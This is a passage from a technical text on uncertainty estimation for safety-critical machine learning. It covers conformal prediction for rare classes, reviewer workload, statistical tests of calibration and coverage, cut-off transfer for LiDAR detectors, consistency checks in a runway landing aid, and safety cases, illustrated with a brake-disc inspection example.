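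On the same X-rays with $\alpha = 0.05$, it was the only method that met the target for all four actions. It chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients, while the other methods never chose it. Its worst-case utility was slightly lower than the 2025 method's, and its sets contained 3.37 of the four diagnoses on average, compared with 3.25 for the 2025 method, so neither method ruled out any diagnosis for the typical patient. Zhu and colleagues leave measures of severity such as expected tail loss to future work.

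These positions differ more in what they assume the decision-maker knows and wants than in their mathematics. If the cost estimates are credible and the losses average out over many cases, as they do for scrapped discs, the expected-cost rule is the natural choice. If a single bad outcome matters in itself and the cost estimates are rough, a guarantee for each action is easier to defend, as long as $\alpha$ is small enough for the harm involved.

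### Rare, costly classes

The plant's criterion limits the share of defective discs that the line passes, so the guarantee must hold per true class. A guarantee per action would instead limit the share of passed discs that are defective. Ordinary conformal prediction provides neither guarantee. If 1.7% of cases belong to the rare class and the target coverage is 90%, a method can miss every rare case and still exceed the target.

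Singh and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 15 public tabular datasets, seven classical models such as logistic regression and random forests, three ways of calibrating the probabilities and ten random seeds. Ordinary split conformal prediction with a 90% target covered only 30.5% of rare-class cases on average. The worst result was 0.8% coverage of failures in the air-pressure systems of Scania trucks, with gradient-boosted trees. Coverage was 4.0% on a dataset of dangerous seismic events in mines.

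Class-wise conformal prediction, which uses a separate $\hat q$ for each class, raised average coverage of the rare class to 92.2% and coverage of the truck failures to 89.8%. It also raised the share of cases sent to a human, which are those whose prediction set contains both labels or neither, from 12.5% to 38.3%. Very small classes remain a problem. Singh and colleagues advise against a plain class-wise quantile when fewer than 50 rare cases are available for calibration, and the oil spill dataset contains only about 50 spills in total.

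The coverage results are believable, since they follow from how the two methods work. They give little evidence of how a deep network would rank its cases, because the benchmark contains no deep networks and some of its data, such as census incomes, bank marketing and particle physics, are not high-stakes.

The cost results are much weaker. The paper sets the cost of a missed rare case at 10 and of a false alarm at 1 on every dataset, whatever the subject. A review pays if it costs less than

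$$C^*_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\text{cost of errors without review} - \text{cost of errors that remain with review}}{\text{share of cases reviewed}}.$$

In the paper's summary table, errors cost 0.340 per case with a cost-based threshold and no review, and 0.143 with class-wise sets, which send 38.3% of cases to review. The break-even cost of a review is therefore (0.340 − 0.143)/0.383 = 0.51, about half the cost of a false alarm. At a review cost of 0.5, class-wise sets would cost 0.335 per case in total, practically the same as the threshold. A more cautious variant, which reviews 72% of cases, would cost 0.380, more than the threshold without review.

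The text nevertheless reports a saving of 38.6% for that variant at the same review cost. It puts the cost of the threshold at 0.510, although the cost of a method that never asks for a review can't rise when reviews cost more. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also claims that isotonic regression reduced the number of reviews for random forests, but its table shows an increase from 26.2% to 41.3%.

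The benchmark also omits the most obvious baseline, the cost rule with a price for reviews. At a price of 0.5, this rule would send a case to a human if its probability of belonging to the rare class were between 0.05 and 0.5. The paper reports break-even review prices of up to 4.35 when a missed case costs 50. With calibrated probabilities, a review could never be worth more than 50/51, or 0.98, so the baseline's probabilities must have been poorly calibrated. It remains untested whether conformal sets save money compared with applying this rule to well-calibrated probabilities.

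### The price of caution

Every abstention uses someone's time. If cases arrive at a rate $\Lambda$, a share $s$ of them goes to review and each of $k$ reviewers handles $\mu$ cases in the same period, the queue grows without limit unless

$$\frac{\Lambda\,s}{k\,\mu} < 1.$$

An inspector who needs a minute per disc can check 480 in an eight-hour shift. The plant's target of passing 80% of sound discs leaves at most about 2,080 reviews a day, which would keep five inspectors busy 87% of the time. If 38.3% of discs needed review, as in the benchmark, the plant would need eight inspectors working 99.7% of the time, and even a small burst of doubtful discs would create a long queue.

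When reviewers are scarce, Singh and colleagues suggest allowing more errors until reviewers can handle the remaining cases. A more selective option under the cost rule is to raise the price of a review in the calculation until the inspectors can keep up. At 20 euros instead of 5, the line passes discs with a defect risk below 0.0004 and scraps those above 0.5, so the inspectors see the discs where they make the most difference. If the higher threshold for passing discs breaks the plant's limit on shipped defects, the plant has to hire inspectors or slow the line.

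Strict limits can make a system nearly useless even when there are enough reviewers. Patel and Jung used Learn then Test to choose cut-offs for their LiDAR detectors. With a limit of 1% on wrong detections, the cut-offs kept a median of at most 33% of the correct detections, even when they were chosen and used under the same conditions. At limits of 0.1% and 0.01%, no cut-off passed the test.

All of this assumes that someone can name the costs. The 50,000 euros for a shipped defect might cover a recall, but a brake failure can kill, and the driver who bears that risk has no say in the plant's calculation. If one person puts the cost at 50,000 euros and another at 5 million, the cut-off for passing a disc moves from 0.0001 to 0.000001. Confirming a defect probability that low would take about 3 million defect-free discs. The cut-off for scrapping stays at 0.875 if the inspector is perfect.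 Calculating the cut-offs for the full range of proposed costs is useful because the disagreement may affect only one of them.

Where harms can't be measured in the same unit, engineers can limit each one separately. Learn then Test can do this by accepting a pair of cut-offs only if it passes one test for shipped defects and another for good discs scrapped. Setting the limits still involves a trade-off. If a stricter limit would prevent one shipped defect but require 10,000 more reviews, costing 50,000 euros, a plant that rejects it has valued that defect at less than 50,000 euros. Where nobody can supply numbers, Kiyani and colleagues suggest working from preferences between actions, but they have not developed a method for doing so, or tested how their existing method behaves when the utilities are wrong.

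## Testing whether the estimator meets its requirements

The engineers at the brake-disc plant now have acceptance criteria, an estimator and a cut-off for passing discs without inspection. They still have to test whether the estimator meets the criteria on discs that were not used to train the network or set the cut-off. Software engineers usually test a program piece by piece, but the layers of a neural network have no separate functions to test. Sicking and colleagues therefore treat the network and its estimator as a single unit and organise the tests into four levels by the data they require: technical tests, global tests, tests on subsets and single cases, and complementary tests. The engineers decide how many of these levels to run for each criterion.

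### From interfaces to single cases

Technical tests work with almost any input. Engineers check that the estimator's output fits the format the next component expects, because a component that rounds to three decimal places turns a defect probability of 0.0004 into zero. They feed in impossible values, such as a negative standard deviation from an earlier model, and check whether the system flags them. If the estimator added weights to the network, they check that training adjusted them. They also measure the slowest responses. They fix the random seeds so that a method such as Monte Carlo dropout gives the same result when they repeat a test.

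Global tests measure the estimator's average quality in the network's own domain and in the wider domain where only the estimator has to be reliable. In the network's domain, the engineers also compare the network's accuracy with and without the estimator, in case adding the estimator made it worse. Outside that domain, they can add blur, noise or false colours to images to imitate a faulty camera. Some datasets, such as StreetHazards, which places sheep and aeroplanes in simulated street scenes, change the content instead. With video, the uncertainty should change about as quickly as the scene does, and a filter that smooths the estimates over time can delay a warning.

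An estimator that fails the global tests is probably not worth testing further. But an estimator that passes them can still fail in the few situations that matter most, so Sicking and colleagues describe four ways to find such situations.

The simplest method is to slice the test data by score. The engineers compute a measure for each case, such as the normalised residual (the prediction error divided by the stated standard deviation), and look at the most extreme 1%. Suppose the network estimates the gap to a cyclist at 1.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the true gap is 1.3 metres. The residual is −6, and a Gaussian would produce one that far from zero about once in 500 million cases. A few such cases are enough to show that the errors aren't Gaussian. The method needs a measure that works on single cases, which rules out the expected calibration error (ECE), and it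 only finds failures that are already in the test data.

Engineers can also vary one condition and keep everything else the same. In a simulator, they can gradually move a pedestrian away from the car or hide the pedestrian behind a parked van, and record where the estimator stops being calibrated. If that happens within the car's braking distance, the estimator fails the test. Simulated images differ from real ones, but the brake-disc plant can avoid this problem by dimming its lamp in steps and photographing the same discs at each step. Changing one condition at a time still misses failures that occur only when conditions combine, such as a dim lamp and an oily disc.

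Experts can also put together critical scenes, such as reconstructions of past crashes or a car leaving a dark tunnel in bright sunshine. The network will probably do badly on these scenes, so the estimator should give high uncertainty. Because the experts chose the scenes for their difficulty, the share of failures is a poor estimate of how often the system will fail on the road.

Finally, an algorithm can search for input regions where the uncertainty estimate is poor. It changes an input step by step to make the estimate worse, for example by raising the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Most existing search tools look for wrong outputs, while Sicking and colleagues want to guide the search by the quality of the uncertainty estimate. This can reveal weaknesses nobody thought of, but it may also produce images that no camera would ever take.

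Complementary tests cover any remaining requirements. The engineers might examine the worst 1% of residuals within the critical scenes alone, or compare calibration between groups of people, since a car's uncertainty estimates should be as reliable for children as for adults.

Sicking and colleagues suggest running the levels in this order so that serious faults show up early. If two similar tests give conflicting results, the engineers should first check whether the tests differ, for example in how sensitive their measures are to outliers. They should also repeat tests with different random seeds. To reach a final verdict, they need to justify how they combine the results. Engineers at one plant might require every test to pass, while those at another might accept a few failures if they can explain why the failures don't matter.

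### From a score to a verdict

If a criterion demands 95% coverage and the test shows 92%, the estimator may be bad or the engineers may have been unlucky. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, turns such scores into pass-or-fail decisions with a known rate of false alarms. The basic check counts how many of $N$ true values fall inside intervals with a stated coverage of $\lambda$. If the estimator is calibrated and the cases are independent, this count $c$ follows a binomial distribution:

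$$c \sim \text{Binomial}(N, \lambda), \qquad \text{mean } N\lambda, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{N\lambda(1-\lambda)}.$$

Suppose 460 of 500 true values fall inside their 95% intervals. A calibrated estimator would average 475, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the count is 3.1 standard deviations below average. The chance that a calibrated estimator would get 460 or fewer is 0.27%. Engineers who accept a false-alarm rate of 5% would reject this estimator.

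The two-sided version of the check also rejects an estimator whose intervals are too wide, for example when 490 true values fall inside them. Valentin argues that narrow intervals expose the system to unknown risks, while wide ones only make it less useful. The one-sided version therefore rejects only counts that are too low. Infinitely wide intervals would pass it, so the engineers need a separate criterion for usefulness.

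Large samples cause a different problem, because the check can then reject an estimator for a shortfall too small to matter. At the plant, a true coverage of 94.7% instead of 95% would make no practical difference. With 50,000 cases, however, the shortfall averages 150 cases, which is again 3.1 standard deviations, so the check will usually reject the estimator. Valentin's solution is a tolerance band. The engineers choose an acceptable shortfall $\varepsilon$ and compare the count with $\text{Binomial}(N, \lambda-\varepsilon)$. Valentin gives typical values of 0.01 to 0.05, which suit moderate coverage levels. But for the cyclist's limit of 1 failure in 1,000, a tolerance of 0.05 would permit 51 times as many failures as the criterion does.

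The choice of rule changes the verdict on the same data:

| Rule for 500 cases with 95% intervals, at a 5% error rate | Number inside that passes | 460 inside | 490 inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 465 to 484 | Fail | Fail |
| One-sided | 467 or more | Fail | Pass |
| One-sided with a tolerance of 2 points | 455 or more | Pass | Pass |
| Show that coverage is at least 93% | 475 or more | Fail | Pass |

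The last two rows use the same 93% boundary but start from opposite assumptions. In Valentin's checks, the starting assumption is that the estimator is acceptable, and it stands until the data show otherwise. This limits the chance of rejecting a good estimator but not the chance of accepting a bad one. With only 20 cases, an estimator whose 95% intervals really cover 85% would pass the one-sided check about 65% of the time. Valentin calls the one-sided check with a tolerance an equivalence test, but in medicine the starting assumption of such tests is that there is a relevant difference, which the data must rule out. A safety claim needs that stricter assumption, as in the last row. Valentin's version is better suited to finding faults during development.

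Checking several coverage levels at once raises the false-alarm rate. Ten independent checks at 5% each would reject a perfect estimator about 40% of the time. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of checks. Valentin prefers a joint test of all levels, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, because the counts at neighbouring levels are strongly correlated and the simple correction wastes data. In its one-sided form, this test lets the observed coverage fall short of the stated coverage by up to

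$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

at every level, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate.

Valentin compared the two approaches on 365 forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at a weather station. Separate checks at 18 levels rejected the forecaster, whose intervals covered too few of the observed temperatures at several high levels. The one-sided joint test passed it. Valentin counts this in favour of the joint test, but that test's allowance of 6.4 points is loosest at high levels, relative to the errors permitted there. At 95%, it accepts coverage of 88.6%, which means more than twice the permitted misses, whereas the separate checks allow a shortfall of only about 3 points. Safety criteria mostly concern high levels, so engineers should test the level that their application uses.

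Another version of the joint test, which also detects forecasts that are too high or too low on average, clearly rejected the same forecaster. A small bias may be acceptable in a forecasting service, but not in a car that tends to overestimate its distance from cyclists. The car's engineers should therefore test the lower bound itself.

An estimator can also pass on average because its errors cancel. Valentin recommends sorting the cases by stated uncertainty into three to ten bins and checking each bin separately. Suppose exactly 475 of 500 true values fall inside their intervals, but only 88 of the 100 with the narrowest intervals do. The chance of 88 or fewer is 0.4%, which is below the 1% threshold for each of the five bins, so the estimator fails because it is overconfident in the cases with the lowest stated uncertainty. The drawback is that each bin has only a fifth of the data.

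### How many cases a claim needs

The plant's criterion allows the line to pass at most 1% of defective discs without inspection. To show this with 95% confidence, the engineers need 299 defective discs and no misses, where a miss is a defective disc that the line passes. If they want to allow $k$ misses, they need the smallest $n$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.01^i\, 0.99^{\,n-i} \le 0.05.$$

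For one miss, this gives 473 discs. A small test is cheap, but a good estimator can easily fail it:

| Defective discs tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 913 | 4 | 52% | Over 99% |

A line that misses half as many defects as the criterion allows would still fail the smallest test nearly four times out of five. The engineers therefore need either an estimator that performs much better than the criterion requires or a much larger test.

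They also have to choose a row before they start. If they test 299 discs and continue to 473 after finding one miss, a line with a true miss rate of 1% has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

The discs used to set the cut-off can't count towards the test. Patel and Jung calculate that a 1% limit takes at least 299 independent cases for choosing a cut-off and another 368 for testing it. The test needs more cases because they allow only a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring the limit met. If a safety argument relies on several such results, they advise dividing the permitted chance of error among them, which raises the number of cases needed.

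The plant may find it harder to identify the defective discs that the network missed than to produce the discs. About 30,000 discs contain 299 defective ones, and someone has to examine every disc that the line passed, using a method more reliable than the ordinary inspection. If the inspector overlooked the same faint cracks as the network, the estimator would look better than it is.

### A cut-off in conditions it was not chosen for

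The calculation so far applies to discs like those in the test. Patel and Jung examined what happens when engineers choose an uncertainty cut-off for a LiDAR car detector in one condition and use it in another. They developed the procedure for safety analyses under ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles. It works as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off in the first condition with Learn then Test, so that wrong detections stay within a limit among the accepted ones.
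2. Use the same cut-off, unchanged, on recordings from the second condition.
3. Compute a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there.
4. If the whole interval is within the limit, the target holds in the second condition. If the whole interval is above the limit, it doesn't. Otherwise the data can't decide.

They moved cut-offs in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They tried two uncertainty scores. One increases as the detector's four networks produce more widely differing estimates of a car's position and size, and the other increases as the networks' confidence that a car is present falls. Before computing any results, they fixed three target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and two looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration.

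Of the 240 results counted in frames (single laser scans), 168 were conclusive. The cut-off for disagreement broke the 1% limit in all five random divisions of the data when it was moved from nuScenes to KITTI. Some changes in distance also broke this limit, but only in one or three of the five divisions. Rain broke only limits looser than 1%. At 0.1% and 0.01%, there were too few frames to choose a cut-off.

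Patel and Jung then looked at what had changed in four of the transfers that broke a limit:

| Change of condition | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% | None reported |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% | None reported |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% | Wrong detections spread differently over frames |
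| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% | Lower uncertainty scores |

AUROC fell only for distant cars. A short calculation shows how a limit can break in rain although the score separates right from wrong detections as well as before. Let $w$ be the share of all detections that are wrong, $f$ the share of wrong detections that the cut-off accepts and $t$ the share of correct ones that it accepts. Among the accepted detections, the ratio of wrong to correct ones is

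$$\frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{f}{t}.$$

In clear weather, 12% of accepted detections were wrong, a wrong-to-correct ratio of 0.136. With $w = 0.33$, this means $f/t$ must be about 0.28. If $f/t$ stays the same in rain and $w$ rises to 0.42, the share of accepted detections that are wrong rises to 17%, which is what Patel and Jung measured. AUROC doesn't reflect this increase because it depends on how the score ranks detections and not on $w$. The per-frame average in the target rose even more because the spread over frames was different.

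The disagreement score ranked errors better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but its values were lower, with a median of 0.12 for correct detections compared with 0.23 on nuScenes. The cut-off from nuScenes was therefore too lenient for KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes. Patel and Jung trained a separate network for each dataset, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a new environment. It is a good reason to choose a new cut-off whenever the network changes, even if AUROC improves.

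A separate cut-off for each condition would help if the car could identify the condition. It can get the distance from the detection itself, but it needs a sensor to detect rain, and that sensor also makes errors. Patel and Jung also tried a common cut-off that had to meet the limit for both near and far cars. It never clearly broke the limit in either condition, but it rejected more correct detections of nearby cars than a cut-off chosen only for nearby cars.

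### Counting frames or recordings

All these results assume that frames are independent evidence, but frames from the same recording aren't. A nuScenes recording lasts about 20 seconds, with labelled frames half a second apart. If the networks mistake a hedge for a car in one frame, they will probably do so in the next ten, and all eleven errors would have the same cause. Similarly, forty frames without errors from one empty road don't show that the system would do well on forty different roads.

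A standard approximation shows how much evidence is left. If $n$ frames come from recordings of $m$ frames each, and the correlation between two frames of the same recording is $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. The 968 rainy frames come from 24 recordings, so $m$ is about 40.

| Correlation within a recording | Independent frames that the 968 are worth |
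|---|---|
| 0 | 968 |
| 0.1 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 47 |
| 1 | 24 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves too few independent samples to test a 1% limit, which takes 368. Patel and Jung did not measure the correlation, so nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth.

They repeated the whole evaluation with the recording as the unit. KITTI has 45 recordings for validation and nuScenes has 150, fewer than the 299 needed just to choose a cut-off for a 1% limit, so even a detector with no errors could not have passed. The 5 results that remained conclusive were all favourable and all at the 10% limit. The data therefore do not show whether the cut-offs are safe in new conditions.

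The failures counted in frames are still a useful warning. Random division could have caused them by putting near-identical frames into both the data for choosing the cut-off and the data for testing it. Patel and Jung checked this by keeping each recording together while still counting frames. The transfers that had failed in at least four of the five divisions did so again, so the leak doesn't explain them. Agreement across the five divisions adds little evidence, though, because all five reuse the same recordings. The detectors were also fairly weak. On nuScenes, where Patel and Jung trained them for about half the usual time, their detections matched only 40% of the labelled cars. A commercial system would probably have different exact error rates.

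A carmaker that wants to choose and test a cut-off for rain at a 1% limit needs at least 667 independent recordings. At 20 seconds each, that is less than four hours of driving, but recordings cut from one rainy afternoon would not be independent, because they would share a car, a day and a rainstorm. Patel and Jung note that some nuScenes recordings come from the same continuous drive, so even counting recordings can overstate the evidence.

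### How tests mislead

Many comparisons of estimators split one dataset at random into training and test data. Lawal and colleagues point out that this makes the two exchangeable by construction, which conformal prediction's guarantee requires. In their own comparison, conformal methods came close to their target on random test cases, but none of the methods that always answer averaged more than 0.75 outside the training conditions. The plant learns more by holding back all discs from one foundry, or everything it produced in winter, than by holding back every fifth disc.

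Such a test loses its value if the engineers keep adjusting the estimator until it passes. If they try 20 inadequate estimators on the new foundry's discs, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Lawal and colleagues avoided this by tuning every method only on training data. Sicking and colleagues suggest hiding some of the tests from the developers, as machine-learning competitions do, and having the testing team keep looking for weaknesses as an attacker would. The engineers may use the new foundry's discs to improve the estimator, but those discs are then no longer unfamiliar, so the test needs discs from another foundry.

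Tests with unfamiliar inputs are often too easy. A common method is to train on one dataset and test on another with completely different content, which Sicking and colleagues call a rough approximation of gradual real-world changes. An estimator that can tell brake discs from photographs of cats may still miss a thin film of oil. In the hospital data of Ulmer and colleagues, newborns stood out clearly, but most other groups missing from the training data did not. A more informative test increases the difference from the training data in steps and records where the estimator stops working.

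Data other than video can also contain correlated cases. Lawal and colleagues had many measurements from each engine, so they kept each engine's measurements together when they split the data. Which cases must stay together depends on what will be new in operation. That may be the casting batch for the plant, and the patient or the whole hospital for hospital data.

An average over all cases can hide a weak subgroup, as it did under mild shift in Lawal and colleagues' comparison. Reporting the worst subgroup can also mislead, because results for small groups vary by chance. Lawal and colleagues counted only subgroups with at least 15 test cases, but even 15 is few. With four groups of that size, a perfect estimator of 95% intervals has a 53% chance of showing coverage of 87% or less in at least one group. Engineers should name the important subgroups in advance and collect enough cases in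 each to distinguish a real shortfall from chance.

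## Using the estimator in operation and in the safety case

An uncertainty estimate prevents harm only if the system does something safer when the uncertainty is high. Engineers must therefore design the whole path from the estimate to the action and show that it works in the conditions where the system will run. Valentin and colleagues' landing aid covers the first part, from a camera image to the rejection of a bad position.

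### From a runway image to a rejected position

The network receives a 224 by 224 pixel crop containing the runway. For each corner, it computes a coarse grid of scores, turns them into weights with softmax and takes the weighted average of the grid coordinates. This average can fall between pixels, so a coarse grid can still give a precise location. Another output layer predicts the standard deviations.

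The mean error was 0.80 pixels with ResNet18, a small standard image network, and 0.50 pixels with the larger EfficientNet B5. With an ordinary output layer, the same two networks had mean errors of 1.46 and 10.59 pixels. All versions processed 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop. The standard deviations were slightly too small, and the team suggests increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

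After the solver has fitted a position, the consistency check divides each remaining difference in the corner coordinates by the stated standard deviation, squares the results, and adds them. If the sum $s$ is above a threshold $t$, the system rejects the image.

Four corners have eight coordinates, and the solver adjusts six numbers to fit them, three for position and three for orientation. If the errors are Gaussian with the stated standard deviations, $s$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $8-6=2$ degrees of freedom, for which

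$$\Pr(s > t) = e^{-t/2}.$$

To reject only 1 in 1,000 good images, the engineers set $t = 13.8$. At 30 images per second, that is about two false rejections a minute. If every standard deviation should be 20% larger, $s$ is 1.44 times too high, and the rate rises to $e^{-13.8/2.88}$, or 0.8%. This calibration error is hard to see in a plot, but it causes about 15 false rejections a minute.

Valentin and colleagues tested the check on their validation images. With the network's real predictions, the values of $s$ closely matched the theoretical distribution. The team then simulated a fault in every image by altering the geometry as if the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The values with and without the fault were clearly separated. The paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates, and a fault of 20 metres would be harder to find. The images also came from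 the same collection as the training data. The team used the known corners to crop them, so the results don't include errors from a detector that first has to find the runway. The last comparison in the printed algorithm is backwards, so code copied from it would reject the consistent images.

The check also misses errors that look like a different position or orientation. For small errors, this covers six of the eight independent ways in which the coordinates can be wrong. If the network shifts all four corners to the left by the same amount, the solver finds a slightly different heading that fits almost perfectly. A camera knocked out of alignment would have the same effect. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the corners' errors become more correlated, and can't detect a fault if the errors are perfectly correlated. A separate instrument that measures orientation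 would help, because the solver would then adjust only the three position values, leaving five of the eight dimensions for the check.

### Wider margins instead of rejection

A robot close to an obstacle can't always discard an image and wait for a better one, but it can keep a greater distance when its estimate is uncertain. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, built a controller that does this. It uses a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is zero or positive as long as the robot is safe. For a vehicle at distance $d$ from an obstacle of radius $r$, with an angle $\alpha$ between its heading and the obstacle,

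$$h = |\alpha| - \arcsin(r/d),$$

which is negative when the vehicle points at the obstacle. A filter changes the planned speed and steering as little as necessary to keep $h$ from becoming negative.

A network estimates $d$ and $\alpha$ from sensor data, so the filter needs a margin for the network's errors. Yun and Azizan use recorded cases with known answers to find the largest ratio of error to uncertainty score for each quantity. In operation, they multiply these ratios by the current score to set the margin.

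They compared two sources for the score, a deep ensemble of five networks and SCOD. SCOD works with a single, already trained network and compares how a new input affects the loss around the trained weights with how the training data affect it. The networks had learned from laser scans of round obstacles with a radius of up to 0.5 metres. In the test, a simulated model car had to get past squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres.

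| Result of 1,000 simulated runs | No margin | Margin from SCOD | Margin from deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| AUROC for recognising the new obstacles | – | 0.956 | 0.997 |
| Time steps with the true distance inside the margin | – | 21% | 70% |

The ensemble was better at recognising unfamiliar obstacles but much worse for controlling the car. On familiar data, the average distance margins were similar, about 0.16 metres with SCOD and 0.18 with the ensemble. On the new obstacles, SCOD's average score was about 2.5 times as high as on familiar data, which widens the margin to 0.4 metres. The ensemble's scores were often at least ten times as high, which widens it to 1.8 metres or more. In one run, the car with the ensemble stopped at the start, while the car with SCOD reached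 its goal. AUROC can't predict how the car will behave because it depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the controller uses their size.

The absence of collisions is limited evidence of safety. The filter's safety guarantee holds only if the error never exceeds the margin, and with SCOD the true distance was outside the margin most of the time. The cars still avoided the obstacles, but this does not guarantee that they would avoid others. Even for these simulated obstacles, 1,000 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.3%.

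The result also depended on the cutoff Yun and Azizan used to remove recorded cases with scores far from the average before computing the ratios. When they kept nearly all the cases, the share of cars with SCOD that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%, because a few cases with low scores and sizeable errors inflated the margin. They compared cutoffs on the same new obstacles, so a manufacturer would have to confirm its chosen cutoff on different ones.

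In a second simulation, a four-legged robot encountered a cube in fog after its network had been trained on clear images of spheres. The robot hit the cube in 97 of 100 trials without a margin and in none with either estimator. Its planned route led straight into the cube and it had no other goal, so this test doesn't show whether the robot could still do useful work.

### What has to exist besides the estimator

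A fallback has to be safe at the moment when the system needs it. Stopping is safe for a model car in front of a fixed obstacle but not for a car on a level crossing, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second has 29 seconds left at 2 kilometres from the runway, which may be enough for the crew to switch to other instruments or break off the landing. At 200 metres it has three seconds, so the system needs either an automatic fallback or an earlier warning.

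The fallback also shouldn't be impaired by whatever caused the alarm, as a second camera would be in fog. Hodge and colleagues describe a design in which separate software calculates which states a machine could reach within a short time and, if any are unsafe, switches control from the learned controller to a safety controller.

If the fallback is a person, the relevant response time runs from the first sign of trouble to the completed action. An inspector in the brake-disc plant can put a disc aside and look at it again, but a driver has to respond while the car is moving. The person also needs information that doesn't come from the network, because an inspector who sees only the network's label and a confidence of 60% has little basis for disagreeing with the label.

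False alarms wear people out, and Hodge and colleagues warn that too many slow a system down and make operators distrust it. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so 98% of the alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to flag only about 0.1% of the familiar images.

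The system can wait for three alarms in a row, which takes a tenth of a second at 30 images per second. This would reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01% if the images were independent. Because they aren't, the real improvement is smaller, and engineers have to measure it on recorded sequences.

Some correct alarms are useless as well. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its network may be very uncertain, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task. They want detectors to ignore such features but list this as an open problem.

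### Logs that show drift

Conditions can change within seconds or over months. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a lighting failure around a warehouse robot and plants growing around a farm robot. A monitor that compares each image with those from the previous minute would detect the lighting failure but not the growth, so engineers need comparisons over periods of several lengths.

For each decision, the log should contain the input or a summary of it, the network's output, the uncertainty, the action, the software version and, if known, the correct answer. The plant could start by monitoring the number of discs that go to the inspector. Suppose the inspector normally reviews 2,000 of 10,000 discs a day. The engineers should judge each day's count against the variation between ordinary days, because discs from one casting batch resemble each other. If discs were independent, the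 standard deviation would be 40, and a day with 2,200 reviews would be a clear warning.

The number of reviews doesn't reveal errors that the network makes with low uncertainty. To find those, the inspector also has to check a random sample of the discs that the line passed. If the inspector checks 100 of these a day and the defect rate among them jumps to 1%, the sample has a 63% chance of including a defective disc on the first day and a 99% chance within five days. A rise from 1 to 3 in 10,000 would be very hard to notice, because even at the higher rate the sample would contain only about one defective disc a month. The plant can therefore use the log to detect a serious failure quickly, but not to confirm from day to day that it is within its limit.

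### When an update voids earlier tests

A test result applies to one combination of network, estimator, cut-off and operating conditions. If any of these changes, the engineers have to work out which results no longer apply.

| Change | What the engineers have to redo |
|---|---|
| New network weights | Adjust the estimator, choose new cut-offs and repeat all tests |
| New cut-off only | Repeat the tests of accepted errors and workload on data that played no part in choosing it |
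| New camera or lens | Record new images, check calibration and cut-offs, and repeat the tests |
| Wider operational design domain | Write criteria for the added conditions and test them |
| New error costs or limits | Revise the criteria and cut-offs, then test them |
| Faster code for the same calculations | Compare outputs with the old version and repeat the timing tests, or repeat everything if the outputs differ |

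New weights have wide consequences because retraining can change the scale of the uncertainty scores even when accuracy improves. This also applies to an ensemble, because the disagreement among its members depends on every one of them.

Hodge and colleagues point out that a lasting change in the data may require a new network, a new detector for unfamiliar inputs and a revised operational design domain. Engineers then have to start again from the specification. A detector that keeps learning in operation is even harder to handle, because the version in use is no longer the one they tested.

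### The claim an estimator can support

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The developers have to show that each component meets its safety requirements. According to Hodge and colleagues, they need approval for the safety case before deployment and have to maintain it as long as the system operates.

An estimator can support a narrow claim about when the system rejects its network's output. For the landing aid, this might be: "In daylight and clear weather, if the position error exceeds the alert limit, the system rejects the position within one second in at least 99% of cases." The estimator can't support the claim that the system is safe, or even that its network is accurate. The safety case needs other evidence that the crew can land or break off the approach after a rejection.

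The two parts belong together because both can cause harm:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \Pr(\text{error accepted}) + \Pr(\text{output rejected}) \times \Pr(\text{fallback fails} \mid \text{output rejected}).$$

A stricter threshold can make landing more dangerous, because the system then uses the fallback more often, and the fallback can also fail. In an invented example, the network makes a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 approaches and the check misses 1% of these errors, so the system accepts 10 errors per million approaches. The check rejects 2% of all approaches, and the fallback fails in 1 of 10,000 rejections, which adds 2 failures per million approaches, for a total of 12. A stricter threshold might reduce the missed errors to 0.1% but reject 20% of approaches. Accepted errors would then fall to 1 per million, but failed fallbacks would rise to 20, for a total of 21.

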